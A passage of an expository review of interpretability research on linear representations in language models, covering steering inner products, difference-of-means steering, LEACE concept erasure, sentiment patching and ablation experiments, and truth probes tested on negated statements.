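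⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ *b*,

where Cov(*γ*) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. To derive it, they assume that learning one concept's value for a random word reveals almost nothing about another's. If a random word turns out to be French, for instance, that says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption is about words drawn from the vocabulary, and it could easily fail for words drawn from real text. They also assume that there are enough independently variable concepts to span the whole space. Even then, one number per dimension remains free, and they set all of these to 1 without having a principle for doing so.

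Under this inner product, the probing and steering directions coincide. In ordinary coordinates, the steering vector is Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ times the word direction. Park and colleagues used this formula to build the vector that replaced "king" with "queen" after "Long live the". In LLaMA-2, most of their 27 concepts were nearly at right angles to one another under this inner product, and the exceptions mostly made sense. The ten concepts about verbs overlapped with one another. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, perhaps because those two languages have similar capitalization rules, while German capitalizes all its nouns.

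### How training could make the differences parallel

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, try to derive what Park and colleagues assume. Their simplified language has a set of yes-or-no concepts, and each combination of values has its own token. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". The model has one freely adjustable vector for each context and one for each token, with no layers in between.

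Suppose the model gives the same odds of female to male in every context that leaves gender open, for rulers and commoners alike. The vector for any such context then has the same dot product with "queen" minus "king" as with "woman" minus "man", so the two differences have the same projection onto the space spanned by these context vectors. The condition holds if all the concepts are independent, but they are unlikely to be independent in real language, where the odds that a person is female depend on the person's occupation, among other things.

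A better argument uses contexts that settle the gender. After a context about a woman, "king" should have almost no probability compared with "queen", and after a context about a man the reverse should hold. The ratio of the two probabilities is an exponential, which approaches zero only as its exponent goes to minus infinity, so gradient descent keeps lengthening the difference between the two words' output vectors. With this kind of loss, the direction of that difference is known to converge to the widest-margin separator between the two kinds of context. "Woman" minus "man" has to separate the same contexts, so it converges to the same direction.

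Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between such differences approaches 1 when only the token vectors change during training. If the context vectors change too, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other with equal lengths, the difference between context vectors also aligns with the difference between token vectors. Probing and steering directions would then coincide under the ordinary dot product. This could explain why ordinary cosines between concepts often seem meaningful, even though the probabilities alone do not determine them.

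The proofs cover only the part of the training problem in which each context fixes exactly one concept. Jiang and colleagues checked the full problem in simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them. The average cosine between word differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.997. They then tested LLaMA-2 on translated sentences. They took the average difference between two versions, such as French and Spanish, and compared it with the word directions for the 27 concepts. Matching concepts aligned better than unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. As possible reasons, Jiang and colleagues suggest that natural language is more complex and that abstract concepts may not fit in one dimension. The LLaMA-2 results support a tendency toward linearity, but not the near-perfect alignment the theory predicts.

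Theories that assume a model has learned probabilities perfectly also don't account for models learning some associations better than others. Lee and colleagues describe research from 2025 in which linear representations of relations between a subject and an object tended to emerge when the two often appeared together in the training data, and failed to emerge when they rarely did.

### Activations as log-probabilities

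Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the requirement that every combination of concepts has its own token. Their concepts can take several values and depend on one another in any way, and some may leave no trace in the text. Under certain conditions, they prove that the final activation for a text *x* is approximately

*λ*(*x*) ≈ *A* [log p(*c* | *x*)] + *b*.

The square brackets stand for a list of log probabilities given the text, one for each combination *c* of concept values. *A* is a fixed matrix and *b* is a fixed vector. To get this result, Liu and colleagues set the softmax probability of each token equal to its true probability under their model of text. They then subtract the equation for one reference token from the others and solve for *λ* by inverting a matrix of differences between output vectors.

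Therefore, if two texts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, and each text makes the concept's value clear, their activations differ along a single direction. The distance between the activations depends on how much the concept's log-probability changes. Adding a multiple of this direction amounts to raising the model's estimate of the concept's probability. This fits Olah's view that the length of a feature's vector represents the feature's intensity, if we take intensity to be the model's confidence.

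Liu and colleagues need several assumptions:

- The model has learned the true probabilities of the next token.
- There are enough tokens with linearly independent output vectors to make the matrix invertible. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that means 4,097 tokens.
- The text and the next token together almost determine the values of all the concepts.
- Replacing one of the chosen tokens with another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, either with or without the text as context.

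The second assumption is mild, but the last one is hard to accept in general. "King" and "queen" clearly violate it if gender is one of the concepts, so the proof has to rely on thousands of less informative tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory on models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. They took the differences within word pairs for the 27 concepts and trained a classifier for each concept on the same pairs. As the theory predicts, the cosine similarity between a difference and a classifier's weights was close to 1 when both came from the same concept and smaller when they came from different ones. This is a weak test because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, the weights of a classifier trained on few examples tend to point roughly along their difference of means anyway, and unrelated vectors are usually nearly perpendicular.

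### The argument from architecture

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute linear directions to the parts of a transformer that read the residual stream. The output step takes weighted sums of the final activation. Attention also carries information between positions linearly, once the attention weights are set. They assume that the residual stream is a running sum and that the same parameters apply in every context. They call a feature "communicable" if it occurs in more than one context and a weighted sum of the output of one of these linear steps can recover it.

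Their main theorem is that a communicable feature must occupy a subspace that is the same in every context. The proof combines the linear step and the weighted sum into a single weight vector, *w*. All contexts in which the feature has the same value must then have the same projection onto *w*.

This is close to circular, because the definition of "communicable" already requires a linear readout to exist. The theorem also establishes only a direction for reading the feature, and the model may store the feature along a different one, as in the example of "cat" and "happy". Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not apply to features that influence attention weights, which are computed nonlinearly, and that they do not explain when a subspace shrinks to a single direction.

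Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its linear output step with a multilayer perceptron. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs and no others. A model therefore doesn't need linear structure when its output step can use more complicated structure.

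Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure does not depend on the architecture, but their model always uses its vectors in a dot product, so the two results are compatible. In an ordinary transformer, multilayer perceptrons also take the middle-layer activations as input, so training presumably favors a simple linear format less strongly there than at the output.

### Why adding the difference of means works

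Suppose a model reads a concept with a linear predictor. A researcher does not know the predictor's weights and has only labelled texts, whose labels may not match the model's concept exactly. For example, human misconceptions may bias the labels for truth. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a research group that studies open language models, proved three theorems for this situation.

The unknown predictor gives an activation *x* the score *β* · *x* + *α*. The only assumption is that its average loss on the researcher's labels is lower than that of any constant guess. The loss is a penalty, such as cross-entropy. It must be convex (its graph curves upward or is straight), and raising the score must never increase it for a positive example or decrease it for a negative one.

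The first theorem is that *β* · *v* > 0, where *v* is again the difference of means. To prove it, let *m*₊ and *m*₋ be the predictor's average scores for positive and negative examples, so that *m*₊ − *m*₋ = *β* · *v*. Suppose *β* · *v* is zero or negative. Then *m*₊ ≤ *m*₋.

1. Replace each example's score with the average score for its class. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so this cannot increase the loss.
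2. The average score for all the examples, *m*, lies between *m*₊ and *m*₋. Raise the positive examples' score from *m*₊ to *m*, and lower the negative examples' score from *m*₋ to *m*. Both changes are in the right direction, so again the loss cannot increase.
3. Every example now has the same score, *m*, which is a constant guess. The original predictor's loss was at least as high, which contradicts the assumption that it does better than any constant guess. ∎

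The second theorem is the converse. Any weights that have a positive dot product with *v* can do better than a constant guess after a suitable change of scale and offset. The labels therefore restrict the model's weights only to half of the space, and the weights can be almost 90 degrees from *v*.

The third theorem identifies the safest vector to add when *β* is unknown, meaning the one with the best worst case. Adding a multiple *a* of a unit vector *u* changes the predictor's score by *a*(*β* · *u*), so a researcher who knew *β* would do best to point *u* along it. If *u* has a component perpendicular to *v*, some possible *β* has a much larger perpendicular component in the opposite direction, which makes *β* · *u* negative. Only *u* = *v*/‖*v*‖ ensures that *β* · *u* is never negative.

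In the balanced example about truth and Europe, *v* was (4, 0) and the discriminant direction was (10, −3). A model with weights (1, 4) is possible, since the dot product of those weights with *v* is 4. But their dot product with (10, −3) is 10 − 12 = −2, so steering along the best classifier's direction would lower this model's score instead of raising it.

The theorem guarantees only the sign of the effect. If *β* is nearly orthogonal to *v*, adding *v* can have an arbitrarily small effect. The guarantee also applies to every predictor that does better than a constant guess, including predictors of a confound. When 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones were about Europe, a predictor of "about Europe" did better than chance on the truth labels, so adding *v* raises that predictor's score too. The theorem therefore explains why the difference of means should work for steering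 even when it is not the direction the model uses.

The EleutherAI post does not explain why the difference of means often detects a concept well in unfamiliar kinds of text, and leaves that question for future work.

### Erasing a concept

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) had already proved a related result about erasure. Every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. A linear edit therefore erases a yes-or-no concept, in this sense, exactly when it maps *v* to zero.

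Many edits do that, and ordinary directional ablation along *v* is one of them. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no concept it is

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *v* [*w* · (*x* − *μ*)] / (*w* · *v*), with *w* = Σ⁻¹*v*,

where *μ* is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of all the activations together. The formula uses *w*, which is the discriminant direction, to measure how much to remove, and then removes it along *v*. The direction that reads the concept best and the difference of means thus have separate jobs in the same edit.

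If the researcher also knows the label of each text being edited, an even smaller change is possible. According to a second post from EleutherAI, the best edit for balanced classes subtracts half of *v* from each positive example and adds half of *v* to each negative one. The table applies the three edits to the balanced worked example. Without noise, a true statement about Europe has the activation (3, 3), which is the sum of (2, 0) for truth and (1, 3) for Europe.

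| Edit | Result for (3, 3) | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation along *v* | (0, 3) | 6 |
| LEACE | (0.9, 3) | 5.1 |
| Shift by half of *v*, using the label | (1, 3) | 4 |

Ablation removes part of the Europe feature along with the truth feature. LEACE keeps nearly all of the Europe feature, and the shift leaves it unchanged. But the shift depends on the label, so it can leave nonlinear traces of the label. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on shifted data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

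Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to test whether language models rely on linearly readable information about parts of speech. Erasing this information from the input to every layer raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect. A method that erases the same information without correcting for correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than guessing tokens from their frequencies alone (2.90). A researcher using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

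In BERT, an older language model, erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time had the largest effect in layer 11, although linear probes could read that information best in earlier layers. A model therefore doesn't necessarily rely on a concept most in the layer where the concept is easiest to read.

### From erasing to switching

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary ablation along the difference of means is the same as LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 in every dimension and no correlations between dimensions. Real activations do not generally meet these conditions, and neither does the worked example.

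They also extended the theory to replacing one concept with another. A common method reverses the component along *v* instead of removing it. Under the same conditions, this is the smallest linear edit that reverses the concept's correlation with the activations. However, the edit swaps the two concepts. In an image generator, it turned horses into motorcycles but also turned motorcycles into horses. The MidSteer method left the motorcycles unchanged. It gives the source concept the relationship to the activations that the target concept originally had, and changes as little else as it can.

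In a chat version of LLaMA-2, Gaintseva and colleagues tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness. At the highest strength in their main results, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and barely changed a score for unrelated concepts (8.46 to 8.48). The simple method did not reduce toxicity and lowered the score for unrelated concepts to 3.11. The comparison is somewhat harsh on the simple method, because at that strength it reverses the component along *v* and makes it four times as large. Still, the result suggests that correlations between features matter in practice.

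### How much depends on the model

The erasure theorem is about loss, not accuracy. Suppose every false statement scores 0, while 90% of true statements score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, so no linear predictor based on this score has a lower loss than a constant guess. Yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly, and the AUROC is 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the examples. Outliers also matter for Belrose's theorem about steering. If the outliers scored −20 instead of −9, the same classifier would still have 95% accuracy, but its weight would have a negative product with the difference of means.

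A more basic limitation is that the theorems guarantee nothing about information that the model reads nonlinearly. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase from a transformer's residual stream a measure of how spread out an object in the sky looks. Within one attention step, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as before, so the model could evidently rebuild it from information LEACE had left in place. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) treats nonlinear erasure as a separate problem. Its method repeatedly edits the activations against a classifier while keeping them in the region where natural activations lie, to limit damage to correlated concepts.

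Some of the conclusions depend on the choice of norm, the way of measuring a vector's size. In the worked example, adding a multiple of (10, −3) raises the discriminant score the most per unit of ordinary length. But activations of the same class vary little in that direction, so even a short step along it is unusual. If step size is measured relative to the spread within the classes, the score rises the most along Σ(10, −3) = (11, 0), where Σ is the covariance within a class, and this is the direction of the difference of means. Belrose's worst-case direction does not depend on the norm, and LEACE makes the smallest change under every norm that comes from an inner product. Cosines and ordinary directional ablation do depend on the norm, because they rely on a particular definition of a right angle.

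Even the smallest edit that removes one concept can damage others. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two features whose directions have a cosine of *ρ*. Removing one by orthogonal projection leaves only 1 − *ρ*² of the other's squared length. An oblique projection can preserve the other feature exactly, but it must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − *ρ*²). This factor is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6, as with "cat" and "happy", and about 7 for a cosine of 0.99.

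The erasure theorem holds for any two classes of vectors, whether or not they come from a model. Suppose a model has two separate features that both predict truth, each with its own noise, and that the average activation is (1, 1) for true statements and (−1, −1) for false ones. Ablating the difference-of-means direction, (2, 2), removes all linearly readable information about truth, even though two features carried it. Finding that no linear probe can detect a concept after one direction is ablated therefore gives no evidence about how many features the model uses.

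The same ablation would work if the researcher had assigned the labels at random, as long as the probes were trained and scored on the texts used to compute the means. The theorem does not guarantee that a direction computed from one set of texts will also erase the concept in another set, or that removing it will affect the model's output more than removing a random direction would.

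## Patching and ablation experiments on sentiment

Only experiments can settle whether changing a model's activations along a concept's direction affects its output more than changing them along a random direction. Tigges and colleagues ran the clearest early experiments, which tested only sentiment, in GPT-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models. The largest model they used has 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

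Each prompt is a templated film review followed by "Conclusion: This movie is". After a positive review, the model should give "great" a higher probability than "terrible". The metric is the logit difference, the average logit of five positive words minus the average logit of five negative ones. A logit is a token's score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities.

### A direction trained by intervention

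Of the five methods that Tigges and colleagues compared, only distributed alignment search uses the model's output as well as its activations. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it, and for a single direction it works as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary direction.
2. Run the model on one review, but replace the activation's projection along the direction with the projection from a review of the opposite sentiment.
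3. Measure how far the logit difference moves toward the opposite verdict.
4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to make the movement larger, and repeat. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The trained direction, which best moves the output, has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the difference-of-means direction, which best separates the two averages. The angle between them is about 30 degrees, so they are clearly different vectors. The lowest cosine similarity between any two methods was 0.73, for K-means and the trained direction.

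The directions also picked out emotional words in ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the highest and lowest 0.1% of projections and asked GPT-4 to label their sentiment. The label matched the sign of the projection for 80% of tokens with the difference of means, 86% with the trained direction and 89% with logistic regression. Most tokens in between were neutral.

### Patching along the direction

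Tigges and colleagues then patched along each direction in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. A score of 0% means the patch did nothing, and 100% means it moved the logit difference as far as swapping the whole review would. They also counted how often the patch flipped the model's verdict. The table gives the best result across layers for toy reviews containing the held-out adjectives.

| Direction | Toy reviews: logit difference recovered | Toy reviews: verdicts flipped | Treebank: logit difference recovered | Treebank: verdicts flipped |
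|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 109.8% | 100% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A score can exceed 100% when something outside the patched direction normally counteracts its effect. Suppose the logit difference is 5*s* − *t*, where *s* is sentiment and *t* is another feature that differs between the reviews. Both are 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, so the logit differences are 4 and −4. Patching only *s* into the negative review gives 5 + 1 = 6. This moves the output by 10, while swapping the whole review would move it by 8, so the score is 125%. Distributed alignment search optimizes for a large movement rather than one that matches the effect of swapping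 the whole review, so the trained direction's score of 109.8% is not better than 100%.

A high score for the difference of means would have been weak evidence if it had been measured on the pairs used to compute the direction. If the later layers only took a weighted sum of the activation, patching along this direction would recover exactly 100% on average for those pairs, whatever the weights were. Each patch adds the part of the pair's difference that lies along *v*, and these parts average to *v*, which is also the average change from swapping the whole activation. The 73.9% score is more informative because it comes from reviews that contained none of the emotional words used to estimate the direction.

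The harder test used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase. Tigges and colleagues kept the phrases that the model already classified correctly, which excluded 17% of them, and made 460 pairs of equal-length phrases. Patching along the difference-of-means direction recovered 27.5% of the logit difference and flipped 17.4% of the model's classifications. The flip rate was low partly because a patch usually has to recover half of the logit difference to flip a classification.

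Some of that shortfall probably comes from the test itself. The emotional words are always in the same places in the template, but they can be in different places in two real phrases of equal length, so the patch may put a neutral word's projection over an emotional word. However, the same problem affected the trained direction, which still recovered 47.0%. That direction was trained only on the toy reviews, so its advantage isn't just overfitting to the template. Tigges and colleagues warn that the method may push activations outside their usual range, which could change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

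They also trained subspaces of two and three dimensions. These did about as well as a single direction on the toy reviews but worse on the Treebank, recovering 42.8% and 35.9% respectively. If sentiment has further dimensions that matter for real reviews, this template was too uniform to reveal them.

### Negation

A direction could pass all these tests by tracking only the sentiment of individual words. "Doubt" is a negative word, but "don't doubt it" is reassuring. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples of negation and compared the projection of the negated word in the first and tenth layers of GPT-2 small. Along the difference of means, 89% of the projections moved to the other side of the average, but the typical one ended up only 45% as far from the average as it had started. Along the trained direction, 96% crossed over and the typical projection fully reversed.

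So by the tenth layer, the projection partly reflects the phrase's meaning. Some individual neurons seem to contribute. One that writes strongly along the sentiment direction responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". This part of the evidence is only observational, because nobody patched the reversed projections to see whether the output would change accordingly.

### Sentiment gathered at punctuation and nouns

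GPT-2 small determines the sentiment of the toy review partly by attending from the last token directly to the adjective and the verb. It also uses an indirect route, in which some attention heads copy sentiment from those words to the word "movie" in the conclusion, and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues traced the task to nine attention heads, the parallel units within the attention layers.

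Patching this circuit's activations at the adjective and verb along every direction flipped 97% of the verdicts, while patching them along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3%. The sentiment direction therefore carries most of the information the circuit uses, but a substantial part lies in other directions.

They found the same pattern at commas in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. In a typical prompt, John hates parties and avoids them, Mary loves parties and joins them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model then predicts whether one of them is "excited" or "nervous". The experimenters held the attention patterns fixed, so that the model could not compensate by attending to other tokens, and swapped in activations from a prompt with the preferences reversed. Swapping the whole phrases ("John hates parties,") reduced the logit difference between the two answers by 75%.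 Swapping only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas, which have no sentiment of their own, reduced it by 37%.

The model relies more on the full stops when more text follows each preference. With no extra text, swapping the activations at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping those at the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each preference, the ratio was 1.15. Marks and Tegmark found that information about truth collects at a statement's closing full stop, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to sentiment.

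### Ablation at every token and at commas

Patching tests whether a direction can change the output, while ablation tests how much the output depends on it. Tigges and colleagues took Treebank reviews that contained a comma and that the larger Pythia classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the trained direction from every token at every layer reduced accuracy to 62% and the logit difference by 71%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

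Removing the trained direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points and the logit difference by 18%. So almost half of the lost accuracy depended on sentiment stored at commas, even though the researchers had not chosen reviews in which commas followed emotional phrases. Replacing each comma's entire activation with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one point more, which suggests that nearly everything the commas contributed to this task lay along one direction.

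These results are strong evidence that the direction plays a causal role in a narrow task. But the ablations used the trained direction, so they are evidence about the difference-of-means direction only to the extent that the two are similar. The random control is also too weak a comparison, because a random direction contains only a tiny part of an activation, and removing it barely changes anything.

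### Later ablations and stricter controls

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed difference-of-means directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The eight directions together span seven dimensions. Removing all seven lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 points, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one point. In the larger model, however, removing the emotion dimensions changed the activations by 8.1% of their squared length, compared with only 0.35% for the random dimensions.

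When Khan and colleagues scaled down the emotion removal to match the random removal, the extra loss from removing emotion shrank to 2.4 points in the smaller model and 1.1 in the larger. On film reviews from the Treebank, the extra loss was 0.7 and 0.6 points, respectively, and no effect there remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is a severe test, since matching the sizes meant removing only a fraction of the emotion component. The squared length of a change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the average figures imply that the matched version removed roughly 40% of the component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. We would expect removing so little to have small effects. The experiment also removed emotion directions, which covered only 41–67% of the squared length of the difference-of-means sentiment direction. It shows that a comparison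 with the same number of random directions can make a concept look more special than it is, but it doesn't refute Tigges and colleagues.

Steering gave clearer results. When Khan and colleagues added vectors of the same size, the sentiment direction shifted the model's preference between "positive" and "negative" at least twice as much as the most effective of 50 random directions.

They also found a practical problem with averages. Subtracting the mean of the four negative emotions from the mean of the four positive ones should give a direction close to sentiment, but the result had a cosine of only 0.04 to 0.23 with the sentiment direction. In both models, a single direction accounted for over 99% of the variation among neutral texts. Removing it raised the cosine to between 0.55 and 0.72. Presumably the positive and negative means differed slightly along that direction, and this outweighed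 the difference in sentiment.

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) reported much larger ablation effects, and in larger models. Radwan averaged the activations for short texts about each of eight emotions and a neutral baseline, then took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. Removing this direction at every layer and token lowered accuracy on Treebank reviews by 5.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and by 37.2 points in Qwen3-8B, which fell to chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points, but Radwan tried only three per model and did not match the size of the change to the activations.

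More seriously, Radwan gets the answer from a classifier trained on the activations, not from the words the model produces, so a fall in accuracy may mean only that the classifier relied on the direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) has the same weakness, since it patches whole layers but measures the effect with a linear probe on the last one. Tigges and colleagues instead measure logit differences, which come from the model's own predictions.

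### One sentiment dimension or several

Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction might split into more specific kinds of sentiment, and raised the possibility that it was only the main component of several directions used in different tasks. *Emotions Where Art Thou* found that emotions occupy a space of a few dimensions, and that this structure carries over to eight datasets in five languages. A single sentiment axis can exist within such a space, but it would capture only part of what a model represents about emotion.

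In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that positive and negative sentiment are not two ends of one axis. Venkatesh patched activations from good news ("accepted into my dream PhD program") and from bad news ("rejected") into the same neutral sentence. In three small models, the good-news patch typically had its largest effect 53–66% of the way through the layers, and the bad-news patch 14–27% of the way through.

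The evidence for separate axes is weak. Venkatesh patched whole activations, so the results show where sentiment matters, but not which direction represents it. Venkatesh also acknowledges that "rejected" may simply be easier to recognize early. The score compares warm words such as "congratulations" with mostly flat ones such as "noted" and "okay", so it partly measures enthusiasm.

Neutral text gives better evidence for a second dimension. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns each sentence into a single vector. The average neutral sentence did not lie on the line between the negative and positive averages. A difference of means computed from literary texts, including nineteenth-century Danish hymns, still had a rank correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of Facebook posts, almost as high as the 0.68 for a direction computed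 from the posts themselves.

Tigges and colleagues' direction for emotionally charged words would produce this pattern. Positive and negative texts both have a component along it and neutral texts do not, so the neutral average lies off the line between the other two. The three averages therefore form a triangle even though both features are linear.

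## Transfer and intervention tests on truth

A film review usually reveals its sentiment through words such as "great" or "terrible", but no particular words mark a statement as true. True statements do tend to differ from false ones in other ways. They are often more probable as text, more people believe them, and a capable model is more likely to endorse them when asked. A direction that tracks any of these properties would separate most collections of true and false statements, so researchers need tests in which true statements are no more likely than false ones to have these properties.

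Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that better data cannot rule out every alternative to truth as the property a probe tracks. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and such statements are nearly always verifiable, widely believed and socially acceptable to assert. If some labels repeat a popular error, a probe that tracks common belief may score higher than one that tracks truth.

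### Failure on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann re-created a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann used activations from late layers of a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, and short statements on seven subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". When they held out one subject at a time for testing, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%.

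They then negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% on scientific facts, which is worse than guessing, and from 72–77% to 43–56% on statements about companies. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so it would score only about 18% on the negated facts. The probes therefore seem to have responded to negation, but far too weakly. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60% when the training data also included the original version of every test statement and 550 negated statements about companies.

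Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes pairs of a statement and its negation, and looks for a probe that gives one a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. A probe can do this perfectly by detecting the word "not", and mostly did so in their tests. In the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for the affirmative statements and 0.04 for the negated ones, and accuracy was 55%. Requiring logical consistency doesn't single out truth, because many other properties also satisfy the requirement. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1.

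Levinstein and Herrmann say that a pattern in a network can predict a property accurately without representing it. Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, they say the pattern must also carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Transfer tests mostly check whether the pattern carries the information, while interventions can test whether the model uses the pattern.

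### Statements in which truth and probability diverge

Marks and Tegmark responded to these failures with simpler and more carefully controlled data. Besides their statements about cities, they wrote statements about Spanish translations ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'") and removed ambiguous words by hand. They also wrote 1,980 statements that one number between fifty-one and ninety-nine is larger than another, and 1,980 that one is smaller than another. They negated the city and translation statements, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they adapted three collections by other researchers, the largest with almost 32,000 statements.

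As with the cities, negating the translations separates truth from the probability of the text. Their correlation is 0.95 for the plain translations and −0.89 for the negated ones.

As a further control, Marks and Tegmark made 10,000 passages that are neither true nor false. A model generated up to 100 tokens of arbitrary text for each passage, and the last token was either the model's most probable next token or its 100th most probable. A direction computed from these passages should capture how likely the text is and little or nothing about truth.

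Marks and Tegmark first plotted each dataset's activations along their top two principal components, which are computed without truth labels. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, the true and false statements formed clearly separate groups, although the models had been given only the statements and not asked whether they were true. The direction of greatest variation among the city statements also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including some of the harder ones. Truth is prominent in these plots partly because the statements in each dataset differ in little else, but that doesn't explain why a direction from one dataset separates true from false statements in another.

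The direction separating true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and roughly the same in later layers.

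Two features are enough to explain this sequence. Suppose that true statements add a vector *g* to the activation and false ones subtract it. Suppose also that the "closely associated" feature adds *p* for pairs such as Paris and France and subtracts it for other pairs. The difference of means is then 2(*g* + *p*) for plain statements and 2(*g* − *p*) for negated ones. The dot product of these two directions is

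4(‖*g*‖² − ‖*p*‖²).

When *p* is longer than *g*, the angle between the directions is more than 90 degrees, and a probe trained on plain statements tends to do worse than chance on negated ones. When the lengths are equal, the directions are at right angles. When *g* is longer, the probe transfers at least partly. Marks and Tegmark observed the sequence we would expect if the truth feature grew relative to the association feature from one layer to the next.

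### One truth direction or two

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler generalized this geometry in *Truth is Universal* (2024), finding that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One direction in it, like *g*, points toward truth for both affirmative and negated statements. The other, like *p*, points toward truth for affirmative statements and toward falsehood for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions and fails on negated statements. *Truth is Universal* reports the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. A classifier that accounted for this structure reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex, realistic lies.

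This account needs two dimensions to explain the data, but a single truth direction still works for both kinds of statement. Balanced data should recover that direction, since the average of 2(*g* + *p*) and 2(*g* − *p*) is 2*g*.

The second direction matters more in some models than in others. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe, including difference of means, on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. In LLaMA-2-7B, the probes did no better than chance on any topic. They beat chance on four topics in LLaMA-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its chat version. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed because the model lacked a consistent truth direction, not because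 the probing method was too weak.

That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Levinstein and Herrmann trained their probes on layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, while Bao and colleagues chose layers around a third of the way through, so the layer may explain some of the difference. Bao and colleagues also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, a lenient threshold. But they checked that the probes were not creating the direction. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the AUROC for one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

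Probes transferred more broadly to other forms of text. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or". For three topics, they did better with "and" than with "or". They also worked on exam questions and trivia, and putting three wrong answers among the five examples in an exam prompt hardly affected their performance.

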